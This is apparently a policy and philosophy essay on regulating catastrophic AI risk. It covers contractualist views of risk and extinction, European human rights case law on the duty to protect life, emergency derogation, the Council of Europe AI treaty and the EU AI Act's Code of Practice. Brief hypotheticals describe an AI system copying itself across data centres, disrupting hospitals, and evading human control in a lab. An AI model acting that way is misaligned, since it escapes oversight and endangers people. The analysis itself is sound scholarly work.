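Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, makes this point with an AI example. A philanthropist can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or fund AI safety research that would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe killing everyone in a country of 100 million people. In expectation, the research saves 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment. But it reduces each citizen's risk by only 1 in 2 million, so on the ex ante view the patients' claims are far stronger. The ex post view doesn't strengthen the case for the research, because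 there is no outcome in which 50 people die. The catastrophe kills all 100 million people or no one, and it is so unlikely that each person's complaint is discounted almost to nothing.

Some philosophers allow limited aggregation, in which smaller complaints can together outweigh a larger one if each is serious enough by comparison. Curran thinks tiny risks of death fail this test. Most people would say that a passer-by must cross a slightly dangerous road to help a choking child, despite the tiny risk of being run over. Curran infers that many such risks cannot together outweigh a likely death.

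This argument is persuasive when the risk of dying is 1 in 2 million but much less so when it is 1 in 100, since many people would think a passer-by could refuse to take a 1% chance of dying for a stranger. How far rights reasoning supports action against AI catastrophe therefore depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well.

The answer also depends on how one divides up the policy. A single rule that reduced the illustrative risk of extinction from 1% to 0.99% would prevent 800,000 expected deaths but improve each person's chances of survival by only 1 in 10,000. A thousand model releases, each with the same chance of a random attack, would together expose each person to a risk of about 1 in 80,000, compared with 1 in 80 million for a single release. Scanlon's theory is about general principles, so it seems fairer to judge the whole practice of releasing models without safeguards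 than each release separately. But a company and its regulator could still disagree about where that practice begins and ends.

Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, proposes discounting complaints by objective risk and not by our ignorance. This could make a large difference for loss of control over AI. A finished model may already have a dangerous tendency that its testers have missed. If they estimate the risk at 1%, part of that figure would then reflect their ignorance rather than chance, and people might have a much stronger complaint than the estimate suggests. To act on that complaint, though, a regulator would have to know what the tests had missed.

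Courts can help relatives after a mid-sized attack, even though the ex ante complaint against a random attack is close to zero. They cannot help after an extinction, although the ex ante complaint against that risk is strong. Even in smaller disasters, the help courts provide needs a moral explanation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) argues that the ex ante view cannot explain why victims of a justified risk should receive compensation.

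Frick accepts that these complaints do not settle every question of right and wrong. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, reaches a similar conclusion about public health, where helping the people most at risk can conflict with saving the greatest number. A legislator who wants to prevent random attacks can therefore respect individual rights and still count expected deaths. But the legislator would then be acting for public safety as well as rights, which is closer to California's justification for SB 53 than to a purely rights-based frame.

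### People who would never be born

Extinction would also prevent future people from existing. Curran cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, philosophers who defend giving great weight to the far future, that the expected number of future people is at least 100 trillion, a figure they call very conservative. That is 12,500 times the number of people alive today, so anyone who counts those lives will see extinction as far worse than the deaths of 8 billion people.

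A rights-based frame has trouble counting the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them psychologically. A contractualist can accept only the last two, because only they give an actual person grounds for complaint. It seems to follow that if everyone freely decided not to have children, and nobody suffered for it, the resulting extinction would wrong nobody.

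Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, challenge an assumption they find in both Finneron-Burns and Frick, that merely possible people have no claims. If such people did have claims, almost everyone alive would be ignoring a huge number of them by not having more children. Anyone who defends these claims would have to explain why they are too weak to require people to have more children but still matter when humanity's survival is at stake.

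The non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, concerns people who will exist. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. Suppose a government's AI policy leads to a badly governed world in 200 years. A better policy would not have made the people living in that world better off, because other people would have been born instead. If the people who do live there have lives worth living, it is hard to say how the policy harmed them.

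One reply is that people can object to how others treat them without showing that they would otherwise have been better off. Someone born into slavery has a complaint against the slaveholder even if that person's parents would never have met without slavery. This argument is stronger against those who maintain the bad conditions than against a government that ceased to exist generations earlier. Courts have faced a version of this question in climate cases, where claimants have invoked the rights of future generations.

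Curran argues that solving the non-identity problem would help less than people assume, because present policies usually change future people's prospects so little that their complaints would be weak. There may be other reasons to protect the future. In a paper summarised by Queen's University, Owen Clifton looks for a reason to postpone extinction that does not depend on maximising happiness, and considers the value of rational activity. Scanlon says that what people owe to each other is only part of morality.

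Leaving out the unborn may change little in practice for a catastrophe within the next few decades. A danger that would kill everyone now alive already gives 8 billion people a complaint, the strength of which depends on how probable the danger is. The omission matters more when a government decides how much the present generation should give up to reduce a danger centuries away.

### Losing control without losing lives

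A gradual loss of control might kill nobody. Suppose that over thirty years a government hands more and more of its work to AI systems, including welfare decisions, budgets and the drafting of laws. Incomes rise and elections continue. But ministers can no longer explain most decisions, and the officials who could have taken the work back have retired, so voting in a new government doesn't change how the country is governed.

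Kasirzadeh notes that researchers usually separate existential risks from social ones by their scope and by whether people could recover from them. The gradual loss of self-government is hard to place because it begins with the kind of administrative failure that rights lawyers already study, but may become irreversible. In Kasirzadeh's accumulative account, this loss matters largely because it can lead to collapse, whereas a rights-based account can treat it as a wrong even if no collapse follows.

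That wrong is hard to express as a loss of welfare. In an electorate of 50 million, one vote rarely changes anything, so each citizen loses very little influence. Under Scanlon's theory, however, people can object to how a principle treats them as well as to its effect on their well-being. A rule that allocates burdens by race is worse than a lottery that imposes the same burdens, because it denies some people equal respect. Scanlon also holds that people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices. Citizens who can no longer change how they are governed could object on both grounds, without showing that anyone will die. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already covers part of this, since it protects each citizen's right to take part in public affairs.

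Security language is less suited to the problem. There is no attacker, and the state, which security policy usually aims to protect, keeps its borders and army. If the AI systems belonged to a foreign company, an official might call citizens' loss of control a threat to sovereignty, but the obvious remedy would then be to buy domestic systems, which would give citizens no more control.

The rights argument still needs a way to distinguish a loss of self-government from ordinary delegation. Democracies hand decisions to judges and central banks without ceasing to govern themselves, partly because a legislature can change the arrangement. A reasonable test is whether a later electorate could take the power back in practice. It would need information about what the AI systems do, and people who can still do the work without them. The test also helps with the non-identity problem, because voters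 born after the handover could complain about how their own government treats them, even if they would not have been born without the handover.

Some people will doubt that self-government is worth much if AI systems govern better than elected officials. Critics of Scanlon make a related point about a person who climbs over a barrier to look at hazardous waste and damages his lungs. They argue that having the choice only made him worse off. A defender of self-government has to say that being governed well is not enough, and some voters may disagree.

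Rights can also take decisions away from voters. *Can Rights be Enough?* (2024) argues that a human rights approach to climate change risks removing the issue from democratic politics and making it harder for the people to exercise power. The same could happen if judges decided which government tasks AI systems may perform. A right to reverse a decision delegating a task to AI would avoid some of this, because judges would protect the option and voters would decide whether to use it.

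## The duty to protect life in human rights law

Philosophers disagree about whether exposing someone to a risk can wrong them. Human rights courts have mostly avoided that dispute by asking what a government knew about a danger and what it did in response. Their rulings matter for AI because private companies build most of the leading models, while human rights treaties bind states.

Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers 46 countries, begins: "Everyone's right to life shall be protected by law." The European Court of Human Rights reads this as imposing a positive obligation, meaning a duty to act to protect the right, in addition to the duty not to violate it. According to the Court's *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), a state must have rules that deter threats to life, and its officials must sometimes take practical steps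 against a particular danger. Both duties apply to any activity, public or private, that may endanger life.

### From one family to a whole region

In 1988 a London teacher who had become obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father. The family argued that the police had enough warning to stop him. In *Osman v. The United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state breaches its duty to protect life if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk to the life of an identified individual" from someone else's crimes and failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. The court found no breach because the family could not identify a moment when the police should have known that an attack was coming.

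The judges kept the test narrow because police have limited resources, people behave unpredictably, and suspects have rights too. Officials who respond sensibly to a known risk do not breach the duty merely because someone dies, and the court tries to judge them without hindsight.

This test suits a case in which police learn that a particular extremist is using an AI model to plan a particular murder, but not the risk that a model might help some unknown person kill strangers. The court came closer to that problem in *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020). Finnish police had let a student keep his gun although his internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to own one, and he then killed ten people at his college. Although the posts contained no specific threat, the court found a breach because guns are so dangerous that a state must rigorously apply safeguards against their misuse. A model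 that gives expert help with weapons might call for similar safeguards. But Finland had licensed a named gun owner, whereas an AI company may have millions of users whom no official has vetted.

The court has a separate line of cases on dangerous activities. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the shanty homes beside it, two years after experts had warned that this could happen. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the court held that Turkey had a duty to protect the people living near the tip because officials knew, or should have known, that they were in danger. States must regulate the licensing, setup, operation, security and supervision of such activities. They must also inform the public and have procedures for finding faults and mistakes.

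*Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008) extended the duty to natural disasters. Mudslides had killed people in a mountain town where officials, despite expert advice, had neglected the protective dams and had no working warning system. The state should have foreseen the hazard, and it had a duty to plan land use and emergency relief. The court gives governments considerable freedom to choose their methods, especially when dealing with natural events they cannot control. The case is relevant to loss of control over AI because it shows that the duty can arise even when no wrongdoer created the hazard.

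Those hazards each had an obvious location. In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in January 2025, the danger was spread across 90 municipalities around Naples and Caserta, where 2.9 million people live. Criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned hazardous waste there for decades, mostly on private land. Officials recorded about 980 illegal dumps between 2000 and 2002.

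Italy had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates in 1996. Studies in 2004 and 2005 found more cancer in areas with illegal waste, although they did not prove that the waste had caused it. In 2011 the US Navy advised its staff in the area to take precautions. The court found that Italy had made no systematic effort to identify the contaminated areas until a decree in December 2013.

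The Italian government argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness, but the court did not require such proof. It accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which was imminent because the applicants had long lived in places that Italy itself had listed as affected. The court also took a precautionary approach. Officials had long known of the general risk, so uncertainty about its exact effects did not cancel their duty to protect people. An important part of that duty was to find out how large the risk was, because a state could otherwise escape the duty by failing to investigate.

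Italy therefore had to assess the contamination, manage the risks it found, study the effects on health, combat the dumping and give residents timely information. One failing the court identified was that some of the evidence had been an official secret until 2013, as Heri (2025) notes in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*. The court told Italy to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform within two years of the judgment becoming final. These measures put the state itself under oversight, including through publication, but they came after decades of inaction. Heri sees the judgment as an important extension of existing law rather than a revolution.

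The UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 covers reasonably foreseeable threats to life even when they are not imminent, which makes it broader than the Strasbourg case law. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden point out in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that it also endorses a "precautionary approach" to environmental harm and mentions future generations. General comments carry authority but do not bind states. The committee has also been cautious about distant threats. In a 2022 case about rising seas, it considered dangers 10 to 15 years away but found no violation of the right to life, partly because the state still had time to act.

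### The argument for a duty to regulate extinction risk

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, who teach law in Hong Kong, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious or irreversible harm. Their argument has five steps:

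1. Many AI experts believe that the technology might cause human extinction. Others disagree and nobody can establish the probability, but the harm would be irreversible.
2. Precaution is a general principle of international law. It began with environmental treaties and has spread to public health and potentially dangerous technologies.
3. The principle obliges states to act, and does more than justify action by those that choose to.
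4. Human rights bodies have made precaution part of the positive obligation to protect life.
5. States must therefore regulate AI development, whether public bodies or companies carry it out, without waiting for proof that the danger is real.

Some of the best support for an obligation to act comes from the law of the sea. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring work on the deep seabed must take precautions where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". For AI, Druzin and colleagues would expect continuing risk assessment, a legal framework for licensing and supervision, and cooperation between states, though they leave the details to others. They also suggest that developers should have to fully understand a model's dangers before releasing it, but concede that this shift in the burden of proof does not yet have enough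 international support.

The argument needs the precautionary principle to be more settled in law than it is. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court or tribunal had authoritatively recognised it as a principle of general or customary international law. The seabed chamber itself described only "a trend" in that direction, and the scholar Arie Trouwborst argued in 2007 that the principle applied only to the environment. Druzin and colleagues report these views fairly and answer that the principle has always been about protecting human life, and that trade law and European Union law already apply it to health. This is a reasonable case for extending the principle to AI, but it does not show that states have accepted the extension.

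A lawyer could avoid this problem by arguing more narrowly that building and releasing the most capable AI models is a dangerous activity. The Strasbourg court ruled on the Istanbul rubbish tip on that basis, without deciding whether precaution is a general principle of law. The dispute over AI would then be about whether this work is dangerous by nature. That is easier to show from the help models could give with pathogens than from the risk of human extinction.

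Critics also object to the cost of precaution. The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that AI's benefits are certain while its existential risks are not, so governments should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues reply that the treaties call for cost-effective measures, meaning the cheapest way to achieve a given level of protection, which differs from weighing costs against benefits. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. However, the principle gives little help in choosing between precautions as different as a duty to report test results and a ban on training new models.

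### What governments know, and who can complain

The knowledge requirement is a harder obstacle. The Strasbourg court requires a threat that officials can ascertain and that is close in place and time. Officials around Naples knew that the waste was toxic, though they were uncertain about its effects on particular people. Experts disagree about whether AI poses any danger of extinction, and in early 2026 the evidence on loss of control was still too inconclusive to show a threat that meets the court's test.

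Governments have heard of the risk. In 2023 Britain's deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But knowing that experts are worried is different from knowing of a danger, and the most the Italian judgment clearly supports is a duty to investigate credible concerns. That duty could still be valuable, because without it a government could avoid liability by never testing a model. A government that tested a model and found something alarming would have the knowledge that triggers further duties, even if it kept the results secret.

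Another difficulty is that the leading AI developers are mostly in the United States and China, so most of the people they might endanger live elsewhere. Druzin and colleagues argue that a state must address threats arising on its territory wherever the victims are, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has taken a similar view of environmental damage. The European Court of Human Rights has been more restrictive. In a 2024 climate case, it refused to let young people in Portugal sue 32 other countries.

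Druzin and colleagues chose human rights law partly because it has tribunals that can hear complaints. This advantage largely disappears in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most. Neither is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. China has signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but not ratified it, and the United States has ratified it without accepting the procedure that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. Druzin and colleagues also hold that the right to life binds every state as customary law, but a claimant may have no court to enforce it. A French resident could sue France for failing to regulate an American model on sale there. Winning might keep the model off the French market but could not stop a dangerous experiment in California.

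It is also unclear who could sue before anyone had died. The European Court of Human Rights sometimes hears complaints from people whose lives are at risk, such as a family who had lost their place in a Hungarian witness protection programme. But such claimants must show a serious threat to themselves. In 1997 people living near a Swiss nuclear power station lost a case about its licence because they had not shown that they personally faced a specific and imminent danger. Like an AI catastrophe, a nuclear accident is improbable and potentially devastating.

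The Italian case is of limited help. The European Court of Human Rights refused to hear the local associations that had joined the case, holding that the rule in its *KlimaSeniorinnen* judgment that lets associations sue applied only to climate change. It also rejected some applicants because they had not shown that they or their relatives lived in an affected area. An ex ante contractualist would say that everyone has a complaint about a large enough risk of human extinction. But because that risk is not confined to a particular area, a court looking for a specific and imminent threat to each claimant might find that nobody can sue.

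### Putting the gravest harms first

Companies have a separate responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles are not legally binding. Under them, companies should find out how their business might harm people's rights and prevent or reduce that harm. A company that cannot address every harm at once should start with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and irremediability (how hard it would be to put right).

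Because likelihood is not part of severity, a grave but improbable harm can take priority over a common, minor one. If a model could help with a pandemic pathogen, the potential harm would be severe by every criterion, even if hardly any user wanted such help. A shopping chatbot that often gave customers the wrong delivery date would cause harm far more frequently, but the company could easily put it right. The test gives a rights-based regulator a reason to prioritise catastrophic risk without having to name the victims or prove that the danger is imminent. It does not settle how much money or freedom to give up for a small reduction in that risk.

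In October 2025 a team at the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities turned the test into a method for evaluating AI models, described in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (Raman, Chabot and Popken, 2025). The team first chooses tasks in which a model could affect people's rights. It then designs measurements of the model's output, such as how often the model gives a harmful answer and how bad the answer is, and finally interprets the results for each right. The team leaves remediability until this last step because it depends on the people using the model. For example, an editor may catch a false statement before a newspaper prints it. Following other practitioners, the team also adds likelihood to the criteria.

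In a case study, Raman and colleagues tested five publicly available models on political journalism. They asked the models to write about Donald Trump's false claim in a 2024 presidential debate that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. They then assessed the articles for effects on access to information and freedom of thought. A model could harm access to information by repeating the claim without correction, but also by leaving it out or denying it without evidence.

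This method would be harder to apply to catastrophic risk. If a model gives dangerous help once in every million requests for it, a test with 10,000 such requests would have about a 99% chance of finding nothing, yet 100 million requests would produce about 100 dangerous answers. The method also starts from a known use, whereas someone planning an attack may use a general-purpose model in a way its developer never intended. It examines outputs only once they reach the world, so it could miss a model that evaded human control inside the developer's laboratory. If evaluators add likelihood by multiplying severity by a tiny and uncertain probability, they may lose the priority for grave harms that made the original test useful.

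### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, the Strasbourg court's parent organisation, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024. It is the first legally binding international treaty on AI and human rights, and countries outside Europe can join. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes it as covering the entire life cycle of AI systems, from design to decommissioning. Parties must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people remedies for violations and set up effective oversight of compliance.

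The treaty has no specific rules on extinction or mass-casualty misuse. Its most relevant provision requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government could use this provision to prohibit a very dangerous system, but it is required only to consider doing so.

The exemptions may matter more. A party need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law and respect democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty could therefore apply to a test in which a model might escape.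 But if a government treated its work on dangerous models as a security matter and moved it to an intelligence agency, it could remove that work from the treaty's requirements for risk management, remedies and oversight.

The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can either apply the treaty's main obligations or address the risks by other suitable means. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway chose to apply the obligations and Ukraine chose other measures. The European Union said it would apply them through its AI Act, possibly along with other EU laws. In the EU, the treaty's value in regulating these companies therefore depends heavily on how well the AI Act deals with catastrophic risk.

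By late October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain and Japan but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and it was not yet in force. It takes effect about three months after its fifth ratification, provided at least three of the ratifications come from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count toward those three.

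### Suspending rights in an emergency

Human rights treaties have their own procedure for emergencies, called derogation, which is a limited and supervised suspension of some rights. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may derogate in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", provided it has officially proclaimed the emergency. Article 15 of the European Convention has a similar threshold and also covers war. Under both treaties, a state may do only what the situation strictly requires and must respect its other international obligations. It must notify the UN or the Council of Europe of its measures and the reasons for them, and report when they end.

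Even in an emergency, neither treaty permits torture, slavery or retroactive criminal punishment. The Covenant also prohibits derogation from freedom of thought and religion and from the right to life. The European Convention allows derogation from the right to life only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

The Siracusa Principles, non-binding guidelines that legal experts drew up in 1984, explain these conditions in more detail. The danger must be exceptional, and actual or imminent. It must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic institutions that protect rights. Each measure must respond to a real or imminent danger, not just fear of a potential one. Derogation is unnecessary if ordinary legal limits on rights would be adequate. A state must end a derogation as soon as possible, and legislators should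 regularly review whether it is still needed.

Judges have interpreted imminence with some flexibility. In *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Britain had faced an emergency after the attacks of 11 September 2001, although no such attack had yet taken place there. It reasoned that a state need not wait for disaster to strike, and that an emergency could last for years. But it ruled against Britain's indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, because the policy unjustifiably discriminated between foreigners and British citizens.

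If an AI system had copied itself into data centres in several countries and was disrupting hospitals and power supplies, the emergency would probably meet the threshold for derogation. But much of the response would not require derogation. The Covenant has no general right to property, and the European Convention lets states control the use of property in the public interest. A government could therefore order a company to switch off its servers, or restrict travel and communications for a short time, under ordinary limits on rights. Most European states imposed COVID-19 lockdowns without derogating. Derogation would matter more if the government wanted to detain people without the usual access to a judge.

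Derogation need not delay a response, because a government can proclaim the emergency, act at once and then immediately notify the other states. It also would not excuse avoidable deaths. If officials cut off a region's electricity to stop the AI system, they would still have to do what they reasonably could for patients on ventilators.

Derogation, which lets a state suspend some rights during an emergency, is much less suited to a danger that might never materialise. A model that could help someone make a pathogen might remain available for years, so an emergency based on its existence might never end. A gradual loss of control over an AI system would have no obvious starting point. The duty to protect life can require a state to investigate an uncertain danger, but the power to suspend rights generally arises only when the danger is close. A sudden loss of control might leave no time between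 the point when the state must investigate and the point when it may suspend rights. Legislators would therefore have to give officials the power under ordinary law to stop a dangerous model before any emergency began.

The rules on derogation partly address the concern about securitization, since a state that suspends rights must announce what it is doing and may have to defend it in court. But a state can use many security powers without suspending any rights. For example, a government need not derogate when its intelligence agency runs a classified test on an AI model, so it need not notify anyone or give reasons.

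## How the EU AI Act handles catastrophic risk

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, contains both rules to protect people's rights and the EU's main rules on models that could help someone build a weapon or that people could lose control of. *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the Act's product-safety approach relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules of the kind European standards bodies also write for toys and lifts.

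The Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. A model is the trained software that produces text or predictions. A system is the finished product that someone builds around a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. Most of the Act's rights provisions apply to systems, while its provisions on catastrophic risk apply to models.

### Rights for systems, systemic risk for models

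The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly because of what people use it for. High-risk uses include hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, policing and border control. The developer must manage the system's risks, check the training data for bias and make sure people can supervise the system in use.

Article 27 also requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. It covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. The organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, what harm they might suffer and who will supervise the system. It must also plan what to do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A welfare office that wanted software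 to flag suspicious claims would have to consider how the software might treat, for example, single parents with irregular incomes.

The Act's central concept for the most capable general-purpose models is systemic risk, which Article 3(65) defines by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models.

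The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes risks to fundamental rights alongside risks to public security. Recital 110, which explains the definition, mentions weapons and unintended loss of control in the same passage as discrimination and privacy. Unlike California's SB 53, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths, so a risk can be systemic without being catastrophic.

The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission can also designate other models, based on factors such as how many people use them. Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, including by simulated attack; assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against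 intruders. No official has to approve the model before release.

Article 2(3) excludes from the Act AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company operates them, and leaves member states' powers over national security intact. A commercial chatbot remains covered even if an intelligence agency also uses it. But a system built only for that agency would be exempt, however closely it resembled the chatbot, and nobody would have to give the Commission a risk assessment or an incident report on it.

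### How discrimination left the compulsory list

A voluntary Code of Practice, rather than Article 55 itself, lists the risks a company must look for. Following the Code is one recognised way to comply with the Act. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

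The drafters changed the list of risks each time:

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination and other rights risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Discrimination is compulsory; companies may add others, such as mass privacy violations |
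| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Discrimination is compulsory; companies must consider others, including privacy and sexual abuse images |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; the same weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | All are on a second list, for "potential consideration" |
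| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider them when identifying risks, but need act only on those specific to high-impact capabilities |

The European Commission's first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already let companies identify risks beyond the six it listed. The Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) put these additional risks in a separate list and moved automated AI research into the category for loss of human oversight.

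The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made the largest change. It required a company to select a risk from the second list only if the company could reasonably foresee that its model would pose that risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The second list was strictly conditional, though critics called it optional, and the company itself decided whether the conditions applied.

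For each compulsory risk, a company had to define tiers of danger in advance, including one it would regard as unacceptable. The third draft made tiers optional for all other risks. A company would therefore have to say how much help with a cyberattack was too much, but would not have to set a limit for discrimination.

The drafters gave two reasons for removing risks from the list. They understood Article 3(65) to limit it to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They also thought the removed risks were better handled under other rules, including the Act's own provisions on AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation, and its laws on online platforms and digital markets.

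### What "specific to" means

The first reason has a good basis in the text, since the definition begins by requiring that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination is arguably not specific to the most advanced models.

*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), objects to adding a second test for systemic risk. A model would first have to be powerful enough for the systemic risk rules to apply, and then each risk would have to come from the capabilities that set the model apart. CDT points out that the Act links systemic risk to a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A modest bias in a model that thousands of companies build on may harm more people than a severe bias in a model that hardly anyone uses.

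CDT also responds to the drafters within their narrow reading, citing research on prejudice against African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans. The research found that larger models understood the dialect better but could be more prejudiced against its speakers. If that pattern holds generally, at least one kind of discrimination grows with capability and would qualify even under that reading.

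The narrow reading also has trouble with the compulsory risks. Older models can help hackers too, though less effectively, so cyber offence qualifies only if "specific to" allows for differences of degree. If it does, the drafters need another reason to exclude discrimination that worsens with scale. Under a very strict reading, a catastrophic danger could even stop meeting the definition as it became more common. If many ordinary models could give the same help with a pathogen, that help would no longer be specific to the most advanced ones, even though more people could get it.

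In March 2025, CDT's European office, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and other groups and individuals protested in a joint letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. They feared that the Code would make a duty to investigate optional and leave the companies that build products on a model to find and fix its problems. According to the letter, the drafters had argued that compliance would be easier if the Code resembled safety plans many companies already had, but most of those plans do not seriously address human rights. The compulsory list may therefore reflect what developers were already willing to test, as well as the wording of the Act.

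The letter's strongest support came from the Act's lead negotiators. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (2025), by Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, one of whom had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staffer, reports that the negotiators wrote to the Commission rejecting the narrow reading. The negotiators thought widespread use of a model could be enough to create a systemic risk. This is good evidence of what some legislators intended, but a court would also have to apply the text they enacted.

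The second reason, that other laws would cover the gap, is weaker. Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants, and the model underneath it marks down people who write in a particular dialect. According to CDT, Article 9 requires the program's developer to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the program's design or by giving users adequate technical information, and the developer may be unable to change the model. The employer must carry out an Article 27 assessment only if it is one of the organisations that the article covers. The Digital Services Act requires rights assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act requires none. Data protection law could apply, although regulators still decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

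Others wanted a shorter compulsory list for the opposite reason. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), from a company that hosts openly available models, accepted cyber offence as a concrete and measurable risk but opposed making companies assess the other three. It called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard, and warned that small developers could not prove due diligence when scientists had not agreed on what to test. Events in 2026 make the claim about loss of control hard to maintain. The concern about small developers is still serious, because large companies can afford to develop their own tests and small ones often cannot.

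Securitization theory suggests that dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks will crowd out ordinary rights concerns, and the third draft fits that pattern. But the drafters defended the change by interpreting a definition, without claiming an emergency or seeking exceptional powers. The dispute also took place largely in public, and the final text reversed part of the change four months later.

### What the final Code requires

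The final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It specifies four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for malicious people to design, obtain or use such weapons.
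- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

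Signatories must also compile their own list of further risks. They must consider five broad types, including risks to fundamental rights, and the Code's examples include discrimination, privacy, sexual abuse images and the concentration of power. This is firmer than the third draft, under which companies consulted the second list only "as appropriate". But a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. A company that reads this condition narrowly could list discrimination at first and then remove it.

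A signatory to the Code must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk it identifies. The UN severity test for companies, by contrast, excludes likelihood. The signatory then decides whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a margin for error, and may proceed only if it is. The Code also endorses the precautionary principle, so signatories accept that principle whether or not it binds states under international law.

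Outside scrutiny is important because each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has met them. Signatories must normally bring in independent evaluators, but they may proceed without them if an early search finds nobody suitable. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives each company's unredacted safety framework and a report on each model. The second draft would have had companies publish redacted versions of these documents, but the final text requires only summaries, and only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

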